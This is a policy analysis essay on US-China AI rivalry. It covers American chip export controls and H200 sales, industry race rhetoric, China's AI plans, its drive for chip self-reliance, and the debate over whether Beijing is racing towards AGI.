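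Until November 2026, the easiest way for a Chinese company to use 1,000 H100s was to rent them in a Malaysian data centre, without any chip entering China. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close this gap, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Suppliers now need a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s, and 1,000 would exceed it. Splitting the order between two sites does not avoid the limit if the sites share the work. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those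 that suggest products or videos.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said that its 2022 and 2023 export rules would restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) report that officials also meant to deny China the chips used in its surveillance systems and broader economy. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, adds another purpose, slowing China's progress towards artificial general intelligence.

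In practice, the narrow aim is hard to pursue on its own. The same H100 can help design a missile or translate a menu, and officials in Washington cannot tell which it will be used for. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, bases its explanation of the whole rivalry on this difficulty of telling civilian from military uses. The controls therefore affect Chinese commerce whether or not Washington intended it, and Chinese officials have little reason to believe that the target is only the army.

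Whether the chip controls work is disputed. In a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, a supporter of the controls quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Both views may be right, since a company that cannot get enough chips has good reason to learn to use them well. The large American lead in compute suggests that the controls have held Chinese developers back considerably, although American companies' greater spending accounts for some of that lead.

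### Selling the chips

In July 2025, three months after stopping sales of the H20 to China, the administration told Nvidia that it could resume them. In December Trump went further and said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which matches the H100 in processing power and has more memory. BIS made this official in January 2026, when it replaced the presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips.

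Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions attached to the permission. Exports must not use up manufacturing capacity that American customers need. The number of chips sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and since they pass through the country on their way from Taiwan, the government collects a 25 per cent tariff on them. The cap reflects a concern with relative gains, because it allows China more compute as long as Americans get at least twice as many of the same chips.

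Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The Chinese government then held up most of the imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. In November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Even so, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the three months to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why.

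By then the administration had also tightened controls on China's access to AI chips. It issued the rule on rented computing on the Monday that Trump left for China, and the rule took effect on Thursday 19 November, the day he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department said it wanted to stop anyone getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centres in third countries". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling, but American companies operating there are exempt if they file monthly reports.

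The date may have had more to do with politics than with strategy. The department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, according to an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Trump has also often announced technology restrictions before meeting Xi, which suggests that he uses them partly as leverage.

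Rendall and colleagues think the US government is not consistently acting as if it were in a race, because it has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling these chips to China. If officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest, it would be very odd for them to sell China the input it most lacks.

But several of Trump's advisers do not believe that AGI is imminent. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For someone with that view, the contest is over customers. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes preparing for a war fought with AI, which calls for hard controls, from seeking economic supremacy, which is more like securing oil. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the H200 sales on commercial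 grounds, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Sacks argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, he wanted to preserve China's dependency, which is useful to Washington only if it can still cut off the supply.

This explains the sales, but not why Washington would allow them and also issue the November rule. The licensing requirement now covers foreign data centres that rent a Chinese company more than about 750 H200s, while 600,000 of the same chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese companies that had American approval to own them. An official could answer that Washington gets to vet the customer either way. A simpler explanation is that different people prevailed on each decision. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit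 to China* (2026) reported divisions within the administration over chip sales, and the January decision followed months of lobbying by Huang. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

At home the administration has been much more consistent. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and Sacks defended the decision by citing DeepSeek's R1, released the same day, as proof of a close race. The government has tried to speed up American developers while remaining divided over trade with Chinese ones. Its willingness to sell chips is good evidence that it does not expect a decisive, winner-takes-all breakthrough soon, but very little evidence of whether it would accept limits on American AI.

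### Models as controlled goods

For years the government controlled exports of AI hardware but not of the models themselves. The Biden administration first tried to change that in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into tiers for chip purchases and would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally repealed it in November 2026, as part of the rule on rented computing.

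On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Export law allows this because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country.

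Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying system. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week with safeguards against its use for hacking, and offered Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed, to a small group of approved organisations. Anthropic said it believed the government was worried that a jailbreak, a trick for getting past the safeguards, would let Fable 5 search for weaknesses in software. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to separate its customers by nationality.

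LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported the company's objection that officials had given it only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic had been calling for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but said this order did not follow fair and fact-based principles. It had also been in a dispute with the administration since refusing to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That makes the motive for the order harder to judge, although the dispute had shown signs of easing.

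The order applied to Britons and Canadians as much as to Chinese citizens, so the episode is weaker evidence of rivalry with China than it may seem. But it showed that the government was prepared to treat access to a model as something it could license, like a chip. Anthropic continued the Fable line and later released Fable 5.2.

Distillation is harder to control. It does not require the weights, so a ban on exporting them would not stop it. Chip controls do not stop it either, and they make it more attractive to companies short of compute. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, shortly after R1 appeared. The accusations against Alibaba and others in 2026, and the FBI's warning that September, turned a complaint about breached terms of service into a national security matter.

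Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the claim that most Chinese advances come from theft or distillation, citing China's large share of the world's AI researchers and published papers. This is good evidence that Chinese engineers can do more than copy, but it does not show how a given company trained a given model, since a team can publish excellent research and still train on a competitor's answers. The number of suspicious messages does not show this either. To know how much distillation helped, an outsider would have to compare the model with a version trained without it, and only the Chinese developers could make that comparison.

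### The companies' part

American technology companies have been telling Washington about a race with China for almost as long as officials have been talking about one. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, April 2026), which supplied much of the material for Transformer's article, documents this. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors.

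Others stood to win government contracts. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

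Companies have found the race most useful as an argument against regulation. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When the White House asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of congressional hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, finds a recurring belief that American companies are doing necessary work for the country's values and interests. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* describes the same argument being used against competition and privacy law.

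Politicians have also cited competition with China in debates over AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned Congress that the United States would otherwise lose to China. Congress did not pass the ban.

There is good evidence that officials had their own reasons for treating AI as a strategic asset, so the companies did not necessarily give them the idea. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials had come back to China, and that the officials had calculated each move to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage at length, even though it describes the race as largely a Western fiction. Officials talking privately had less need to please voters or donors, though they knew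 they were talking to journalists.

The people who designed the 2022 controls also came mostly from research and government. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who became technology advisers at the White House. But Open Philanthropy, a foundation that once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, funded two of the think tanks that shaped the administration's views. The foundation, now under a new name, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

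American companies disagreed about chip controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for tighter ones so that China could not build powerful AI first. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies appealed to the race with China, so that argument alone could not have decided the policy. The president's priorities seem to have mattered too. In 2022 the Biden administration imposed controls that cost Nvidia sales in China, one of its largest markets. Three years later Nvidia lobbied a president who cared more about exports and less about AGI, and it got permission to sell the H200 there.

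## How China came to treat AI as a strategic asset

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. Experts had thought machines were at least a decade away from mastering it. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, a 19-year-old from China who was then the best player in the world. Two months later China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

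### The plan of July 2017

The State Council set targets for three dates, which appear in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017):

| Date | Standing in the world | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries overall | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Ahead in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
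| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion. Jeffrey Ding, who co-developed the test for strategic assets, calculated in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) that the first target alone meant a tenfold increase in three years. He also called the line between the core industry and related industries fuzzy, which gives officials some freedom in deciding whether they have met a target.

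The State Council's first reason for calling AI strategic was rivalry between states. It argued that the main developed countries were already using AI to strengthen their economies and security, so China had to plan for AI at the national level too. The council also wanted a new source of growth for a slowing economy. It expected AI to help the government care for an ageing population, improve schools, hospitals and courts, and keep order. To keep order, it envisaged systems that could detect changes in a group's thinking and mood early enough for officials to act.

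One of the plan's aims was to increase China's comprehensive national power, a total that Chinese analysts had been trying to calculate since the 1980s. The Chinese government therefore tied AI to national power less than a year after the Obama White House had treated AI mainly as a research and regulatory matter.

The State Council acknowledged how far behind China was, listing original theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and top researchers among the things the country lacked. The plan's three dated targets do not mention AGI, but its list of basic research topics includes general AI.

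In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) warned against seeing the plan as a moonshot, because the Moon landing had one clear goal. They thought the State Council had a long list of wishes and little idea of how to fulfil them beyond spending money, and that some of the plan's passages were there only to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy. They still expected the plan to matter because officials had committed real political capital to it.

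### Did AlphaGo cause the plan?

The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, shocked the United States in 1957 and led it to spend heavily on science. In *China's Sputnik moment*, a book extract published by TVO, the investor Kai-Fu Lee compares AlphaGo's effect on China to Sputnik's effect on the United States. He begins with Ke Jie slumped in his chair during his match against AlphaGo in May 2017.

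Ke Jie's loss came too late to have caused the plan. Elsa Kania reported in *China's AI Agenda Advances* (The Diplomat, 2018) that by July 2016, ten months before the match, the central authorities had approved the drafting of the plan.

Lee Sedol's defeat is a more likely trigger, since the approval came within four months of it. Two professors who had advised on the plan told the New York Times that the defeat was a "Sputnik moment" for officials. Ding relies on their account, but Quartz noted that the newspaper did not name them. The professors were in a position to know, but two anonymous sources are weak evidence for such a widely repeated story.

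Much of the groundwork was also laid before the match. In 2015 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, proposed a "China Brain" project, in which the state would invest heavily in AI and help capable companies build platforms for others to use. He was even willing to take military money. The 2017 plan resembles his proposal, and Kania thought that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent might well have advised on the plan. Also in 2015, the State Council launched its "Internet Plus" campaign to bring the internet into older industries. In May 2016 four government bodies issued the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (translated by CSET) to carry out the campaign. AlphaGo had won only two months earlier, which is a short time for four bodies to agree on a plan, so they had probably started before the match.

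The drafters of the 2017 plan also built on research led by Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2016) acknowledged that AlphaGo had attracted attention but put more weight on slower changes, such as the spread of phones and sensors, the growth of data, and demand from cities, hospitals and factories. He thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years. He preferred systems that combine people and machines, which may help explain why AGI has a small place in the plan.

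The government's next steps do not look like panic either. In the summer of 2016 it announced 15 science and technology "megaprojects", which come with substantial funding, and AI was not one of them. AI became the sixteenth in February 2017.

The White House had published its AI reports in October 2016, and Ding found evidence that Chinese officials used American strategy as a reference point. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, in their part of the analysis by Creemers and colleagues, thought the science ministry also played a role, as it was losing influence and stood to regain some by running a national AI programme.

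AlphaGo probably got the attention of senior leaders and sped up a plan that officials, academics and companies already wanted, so it explains the plan's timing better than its contents.

### How the leadership talks about AI

In October 2018 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Communist Party. At these sessions an expert briefs the members and then Xi speaks, and officials across the country study the published summary to learn his priorities. Xi wanted China to "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition" (quoted in American Foreign Policy Council, *China’s AI Ambitions and U.S. Competition*, 2025). That autumn Tan, a computer-vision researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also lectured the country's top legislators on AI (Tan, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and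 Policy*, 2018).

Xi led another session on AI in April 2025, after ChatGPT had come out and the United States had restricted sales of the best chips to China. He stressed self-reliance and practical uses, and told officials to draw on the "new national system", which organises state and private effort.

Neither session produced a call for AGI. The Politburo had come closer in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when it told officials to take the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously and to guard against the risks. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that does many jobs instead of one, as ChatGPT already does.

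Practical use has had far more attention. In March 2024 Premier Li Qiang introduced "AI Plus", a campaign to put AI to work across the economy, and in August 2025 the State Council issued detailed guidance for carrying it out. The guidance sets no target for AGI, but it calls for AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as planning and booking a trip, with little supervision.)

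It is unclear what would count as reaching 90 per cent. If owning a phone with a built-in assistant is enough, China could get there just by waiting for people to replace their phones. Regular use is a harder test, and Microsoft estimated that about 15 per cent of working-age Chinese were using AI in late 2025.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026 to guide policy until 2030, confirmed that AI had become a higher priority. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. The new plan makes only a modest mention of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, encouraging exploration of "development pathways" towards it. In the same forum, Triolo took the phrase to mean AGI, while Johanna Costigan, a writer on China, preferred "general-purpose AI". Costigan also pointed out that the government's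 2026 work report, which covers one year instead of five, did not mention the subject.

The plan's choice of verb may be more informative than its mention of AGI. Chorzempa found that the planners wanted to "accelerate" one AI programme after another, but only to explore AGI. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, went further and told a congressional committee that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers at all. That seems a little too strong, given the line in the Five-Year Plan. Chinese leaders are interested in AGI, but they have not set a date, a budget or a target for it, as they have for the use of ordinary AI.

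### From targets to local money

Beijing's targets reach companies through ministries and local governments. In November 2017 the science ministry set up an office to carry out the AI plan, with at least 15 government and military bodies involved. The following month the industry ministry issued more specific goals for 2020, which appear in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The ministry had called in 30 leading companies to help choose the indicators. The government also assigned fields to a "national team" of companies: self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek.

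Meanwhile, as many as 19 cities and provinces worked on their own AI policies. Some acted before the national plan came out. Tianjin, for example, announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier.

Much of the money goes through government guidance funds, which buy shares in companies that fit official priorities. China has more than 2,000 of them, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, a summary of research by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire. The city government of Liuzhou, for example, invested 200 million yuan in UBTECH, a Shenzhen robot maker, to bring its robots into the local car industry. UBTECH also benefited from land grants, nearby suppliers and industrial customers. Its Liuzhou plant finished its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and reportedly its thousandth that December. The investment brought the city a factory and advanced Beijing's robotics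 goals, though the production figures don't show whether the robots do useful work.

Local governments can also waste a lot of money this way. They raced to build data centres to meet Beijing's targets for digital infrastructure, often without checking whether there was enough power or demand, or whether the buildings would suit AI. This helps explain why so many of China's data centres may be idle.

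Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, described how the new Five-Year Plan tries to fix this. Central planners are taking back control over where data centres go and extending a national computing network that sends work to centres with spare capacity. A company in Shanghai might run a job on machines in a distant province. Companies and government offices are supposed to give up their own small server rooms and rent from large cloud providers such as Alibaba and Huawei. Only about 28 per cent of Chinese organisations' computing is in the cloud, on one state-backed think tank's measure, compared with 60 per cent in the United States. Pooling should help ordinary users most, but it doesn't provide the advanced chips needed to train a frontier model.

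The finance ministry has proposed giving Chinese suppliers a further advantage in public procurement. Buyers would take 20 per cent off the price of domestic products when they compare bids. If a foreign supplier offered a server for 100,000 yuan and a Chinese one offered a similar server for 115,000, the buyer would treat the Chinese bid as 92,000 and it would win, though the buyer would still pay 115,000. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have also reportedly had their electricity costs cut by as much as half.

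Charles Sun, a Yale fellow also writing for DigiChina, argued that such incentives usually make orders unnecessary. Z.ai adapted its GLM models to chips from Huawei and another Chinese designer, Cambricon, before the Five-Year Plan was final, because large public contracts had in practice come to depend on using Chinese chips. Sun warned that companies will follow the subsidies even if the government has backed the wrong technology.

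Chinese leaders call this mixture of state direction and private enterprise the "new national system" (*xinxing juguo tizhi*). Under the old system, which produced China's atomic bomb and its first satellite, the state set the task and its own institutes did the work. The state still chooses the goals and concentrates money and people on them, but companies now do much of the work and compete with one another. In the 2017 AI plan, the State Council had already promised both to concentrate forces on major projects and to let the market lead. Planners in 2026 want leading companies to have more say over which technical approach to take, whom to work with and how to spend state research money. Ben Murphy, a translator at Georgetown, read this as an admission that discoveries in state universities still too rarely become products.

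The balance between state and market differs from one part of AI to another. Nobody in government seems to tell DeepSeek or Moonshot AI what kind of model to build. Chipmaking is much closer to the old system of state direction, in large part because of American policy.

### Chips and self-reliance

China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted chip sales to it. Its two largest contract chipmakers are Hua Hong, founded in the 1990s, and SMIC, founded in 2000. In 2014 the government set out to lead the world in every major part of the industry by 2030. But Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Chinese chips while they could get better ones from Nvidia, which had more than 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023.

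According to Chan, two rounds of American restrictions turned an old Chinese ambition into a priority for the whole government. Donald Trump's first administration stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei and kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Joe Biden's administration added further controls in 2022 and 2023. The controls gave Chinese chip designers customers who could not buy better chips elsewhere, which subsidies had not done. Those customers now help Huawei and Cambricon improve the software that runs on their chips, and better software should attract more customers.

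Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of China's AI chips in 2025, and about half of those came from Huawei. The Chinese share had grown greatly in a few years, partly because Washington had removed much of the competition. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's. Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting hundreds of weaker chips into a single system. Such a system uses more electricity than an American equivalent, but China has so much electricity that the drawback is tolerable.

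Manufacturing is the harder problem. Without ASML's best machines, SMIC has to print the finest circuits in several passes on older equipment, which spoils more chips and makes the usable ones expensive. Chinese manufacturers hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within a year or two. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the kind of machine that ASML is barred from selling to China, although commercial use is probably years away. The Five-Year Plan authorises "extraordinary measures" to break through the restrictions, and its main concern is chips.

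Chan concluded that the controls slow Chinese AI now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer run. This is hard to establish because nobody knows how far the 2014 programme would have got without the controls. Schaefer doubts that the state can do much more to speed up chip research, since the remaining problems are for engineers to solve. Still, fewer Chinese AI companies would probably have moved to domestic chips if Nvidia's had stayed on sale.

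The Chinese government's decision to hold up most imports of the H200 shows how firmly it is now committed to self-reliance. It was willing to leave its own AI companies short of compute so that Chinese chipmakers would keep their customers. Therefore, even if the United States lifted all its chip export controls, American chipmakers would probably not regain the market they had in China in 2022.

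### Keeping companies and people at home

In 2017 the Chinese government encouraged its AI companies to buy businesses, invest in start-ups and open laboratories abroad. It also ran recruitment schemes, such as the Thousand Talents plan, to bring scientists to China. American officials worried about what China was taking from Silicon Valley.

Now that China has companies and researchers that others want, its government has become more concerned about losing them. In early 2025 the authorities advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. They reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain them to gain leverage in negotiations. The second fear had a precedent in Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, whom Canada arrested in 2018 at the request of the United States. The advice was not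 a formal ban, but entrepreneurs who depend on official goodwill may feel obliged to follow it.

The government already had ways to influence companies from the inside. In 2018 Ding described its experiments with Communist Party committees in large technology companies and with "special management shares", which give the state more say in a company than its stake alone would. The law also requires companies to cooperate with the security services, according to the American Foreign Policy Council. These powers do not necessarily prevent founders from selling a start-up to a foreign buyer.

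Chinese founders started Manus, a maker of AI agents, in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion, and in 2026 the Chinese government blocked the purchase. The government was more likely trying to keep a skilled team and deter other founders from moving their companies abroad and selling them to foreign buyers than to protect a rival to the best American models. Manus had not developed a frontier model, and its agent had relied partly on Anthropic's Claude.

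In Ding and Dafoe's terms, the sale had an externality, because the founders and investors would collect the money while China as a whole would lose the engineers and whatever they built next. By blocking it, the government asserted a claim over a company that had moved its headquarters out of the country. This may keep some companies Chinese, but it also gives ambitious founders who hope for foreign investors a reason to start somewhere else.

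## What the evidence shows about China's motives

Decisions that cause losses are better evidence of a government's motives than speeches, because a government rarely accepts losses for something it does not want. The Chinese government held up imports of H200 chips, which deprived its AI companies of compute they badly wanted, and blocked the sale of Manus, which cost investors a great deal of money.

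### Six motives

The Chinese government could want advanced AI for at least six reasons, and much of what it does fits several of them. A new chip factory, for example, creates jobs, supplies the army and reduces dependence on Taiwan. To separate the motives, it helps to look for behaviour that only one of them would explain.

| Motive | What the government wants from AI | What to expect from this motive but not from the others |
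|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Higher output and productivity | Officials let companies use the best and cheapest tools, including American ones |
| Party control | A population that the Communist Party can watch and persuade | Officials delay a useful product because of what it might tell people |
| Military strength | Better weapons, intelligence and planning | The state pays for systems that have no civilian buyer |
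| Independence | Supplies that no foreign government can cut off | Officials push companies towards worse Chinese products when better foreign ones are on sale |
| International standing | Respect abroad and a say in the rules | The state pays for things that mainly benefit foreigners |
| Primacy over the United States | A position above its rival | The government accepts a loss if the United States loses more |

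The evidence for independence is the clearest. A government that cared only about growth would have let the H200s in.

The government has also held back a leading Chinese company to keep control of information. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, ERNIE, in March 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, but could not release it to the public until months later, when the internet regulator had finished its rules and granted a licence, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. Control was still the regulators' main concern in July 2026, when a group of China specialists visited the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that when Chinese regulators talk about AI safety, they mostly mean keeping politically sensitive material out of chatbots' answers.

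The best evidence that growth motivates China may be how the state judges its officials. Graylin and colleagues report that regional leaders' assessments depend on job creation, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. Those targets give officials good reason to attract a robot factory, but much less reason to pay for an AI model that might put local people out of work.

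China is clearly seeking international standing through AI, but it has committed little to the effort so far. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai. No major Western democracy was among the founders. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years.

Primacy is the hardest motive to identify. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, but a leader who wanted only prosperity might say the same. Clearer evidence of primacy would be Beijing rejecting an offer that would benefit China but benefit the United States more. The Manus decision comes close because it denied an American company something useful, but the wish to keep skilled engineers explains it just as well.

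### The dispute over AGI

The argument over whether China is racing the United States to AGI is mainly about whether the Chinese government is trying to get there first because it fears the consequences of coming second. Both sides accept that China wants powerful AI, but a state can fund AGI research for decades without racing, as many do with fusion power.

Chan, who told Congress in April 2026 that AGI was not Beijing's goal, thinks Chinese policymakers value AI as a general-purpose technology that can improve many industries. He says Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical products. To make their models more efficient, many use a mixture-of-experts design, which reduces the computing needed for each answer by using only some of the model's parameters for each piece of text. They also use quantization, which stores the parameters as shorter, less precise numbers.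 The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2026 book chapter, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, say that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers regard today's models as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. It is also unclear whether China's top leaders would welcome AGI. They want AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the race to AGI is between American companies.

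ChinaTalk reached a similar conclusion in April 2025 in an imaginary debate between a believer in the race and a sceptic. It judged the sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy.

Matthew Johnson argues the opposite in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025). He thinks Beijing wants both AGI and everyday use of AI, and expects each to help the other. In his account, everyday use makes money and earns the Party legitimacy, while breakthroughs would give China a general intelligence that no foreign government controls. If he is right, the AI Plus campaign is part of the pursuit of AGI, and its targets for everyday use are not evidence that Beijing lacks interest in frontier AI.

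Much of his evidence comes from cities and provinces. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, was a computer-vision expert who had returned from the University of California. He was to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city adopted measures to pool computing capacity, pay for research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. Anhui province had its own three-year plan for general AI, and in April 2025 Shanghai named five branches of AGI research to support.

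Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Daniels and Chang's paper, had already taken China's AGI ambitions seriously. In *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, Hannas and Chang (2021) described a state-backed plan to make breakthroughs by modelling human cognition, and said that Chinese leaders wanted a "first-mover advantage". That phrase is better evidence of a race than research funding, because it concerns being first. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a later CSET study, examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most were about routine applications, but enough dealt with precursors of AGI for the researchers to conclude that China's claims to be working towards it were genuine.

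Johnson is convincing about the Beijing institute, whose purpose is plainly AGI, but less so about national policy. He says Xi's 2018 speech on AI presupposed AGI, although Xi did not use the term. He also says the State Council's 2025 guidance "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark of modernisation, but the passages he relies on are about agents and large models, and calling these AGI is his own interpretation. If every general-purpose model counts as AGI, Johnson and Chan are describing much the same policy in different words, and it is hard to imagine an official document that could prove Johnson wrong.

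One way to weigh the rest of the evidence is to ask how likely each item would be under either reading:

New odds of a race = old odds × (chance of the evidence if China is racing ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

A speech calling AI a strategic technology would be almost certain under either explanation of China's motives. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore close to 1, and the speech should not change anyone's view of which explanation is right.

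### What officials write

In April 2023 the Politburo used the ambiguous phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate points out that a couple of months later an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, referred to the Politburo meeting and explained the phrase as meaning systems that can do many tasks, in contrast to specialised AI. The article described these systems as being at an early stage. The sceptic also notes that the industry ministry then made *tongyong rengong zhineng* a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces.

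The strongest text for the view that China is in an AI race is another *People's Daily* article, from February 2025. Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote that the world was passing from weak to strong AI and called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". This is some evidence that he thought China was in a race. But Gao also headed Peng Cheng Laboratory, which MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes as a state-backed centre that brings companies and institutes together to train large models. He therefore had reason to stress the importance of his field whatever the leadership thought.

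Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of the Party's science and technology commission, said around the same time that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". His statement should count for very little as evidence, since a government that was racing might well say the same thing to reassure its rival.

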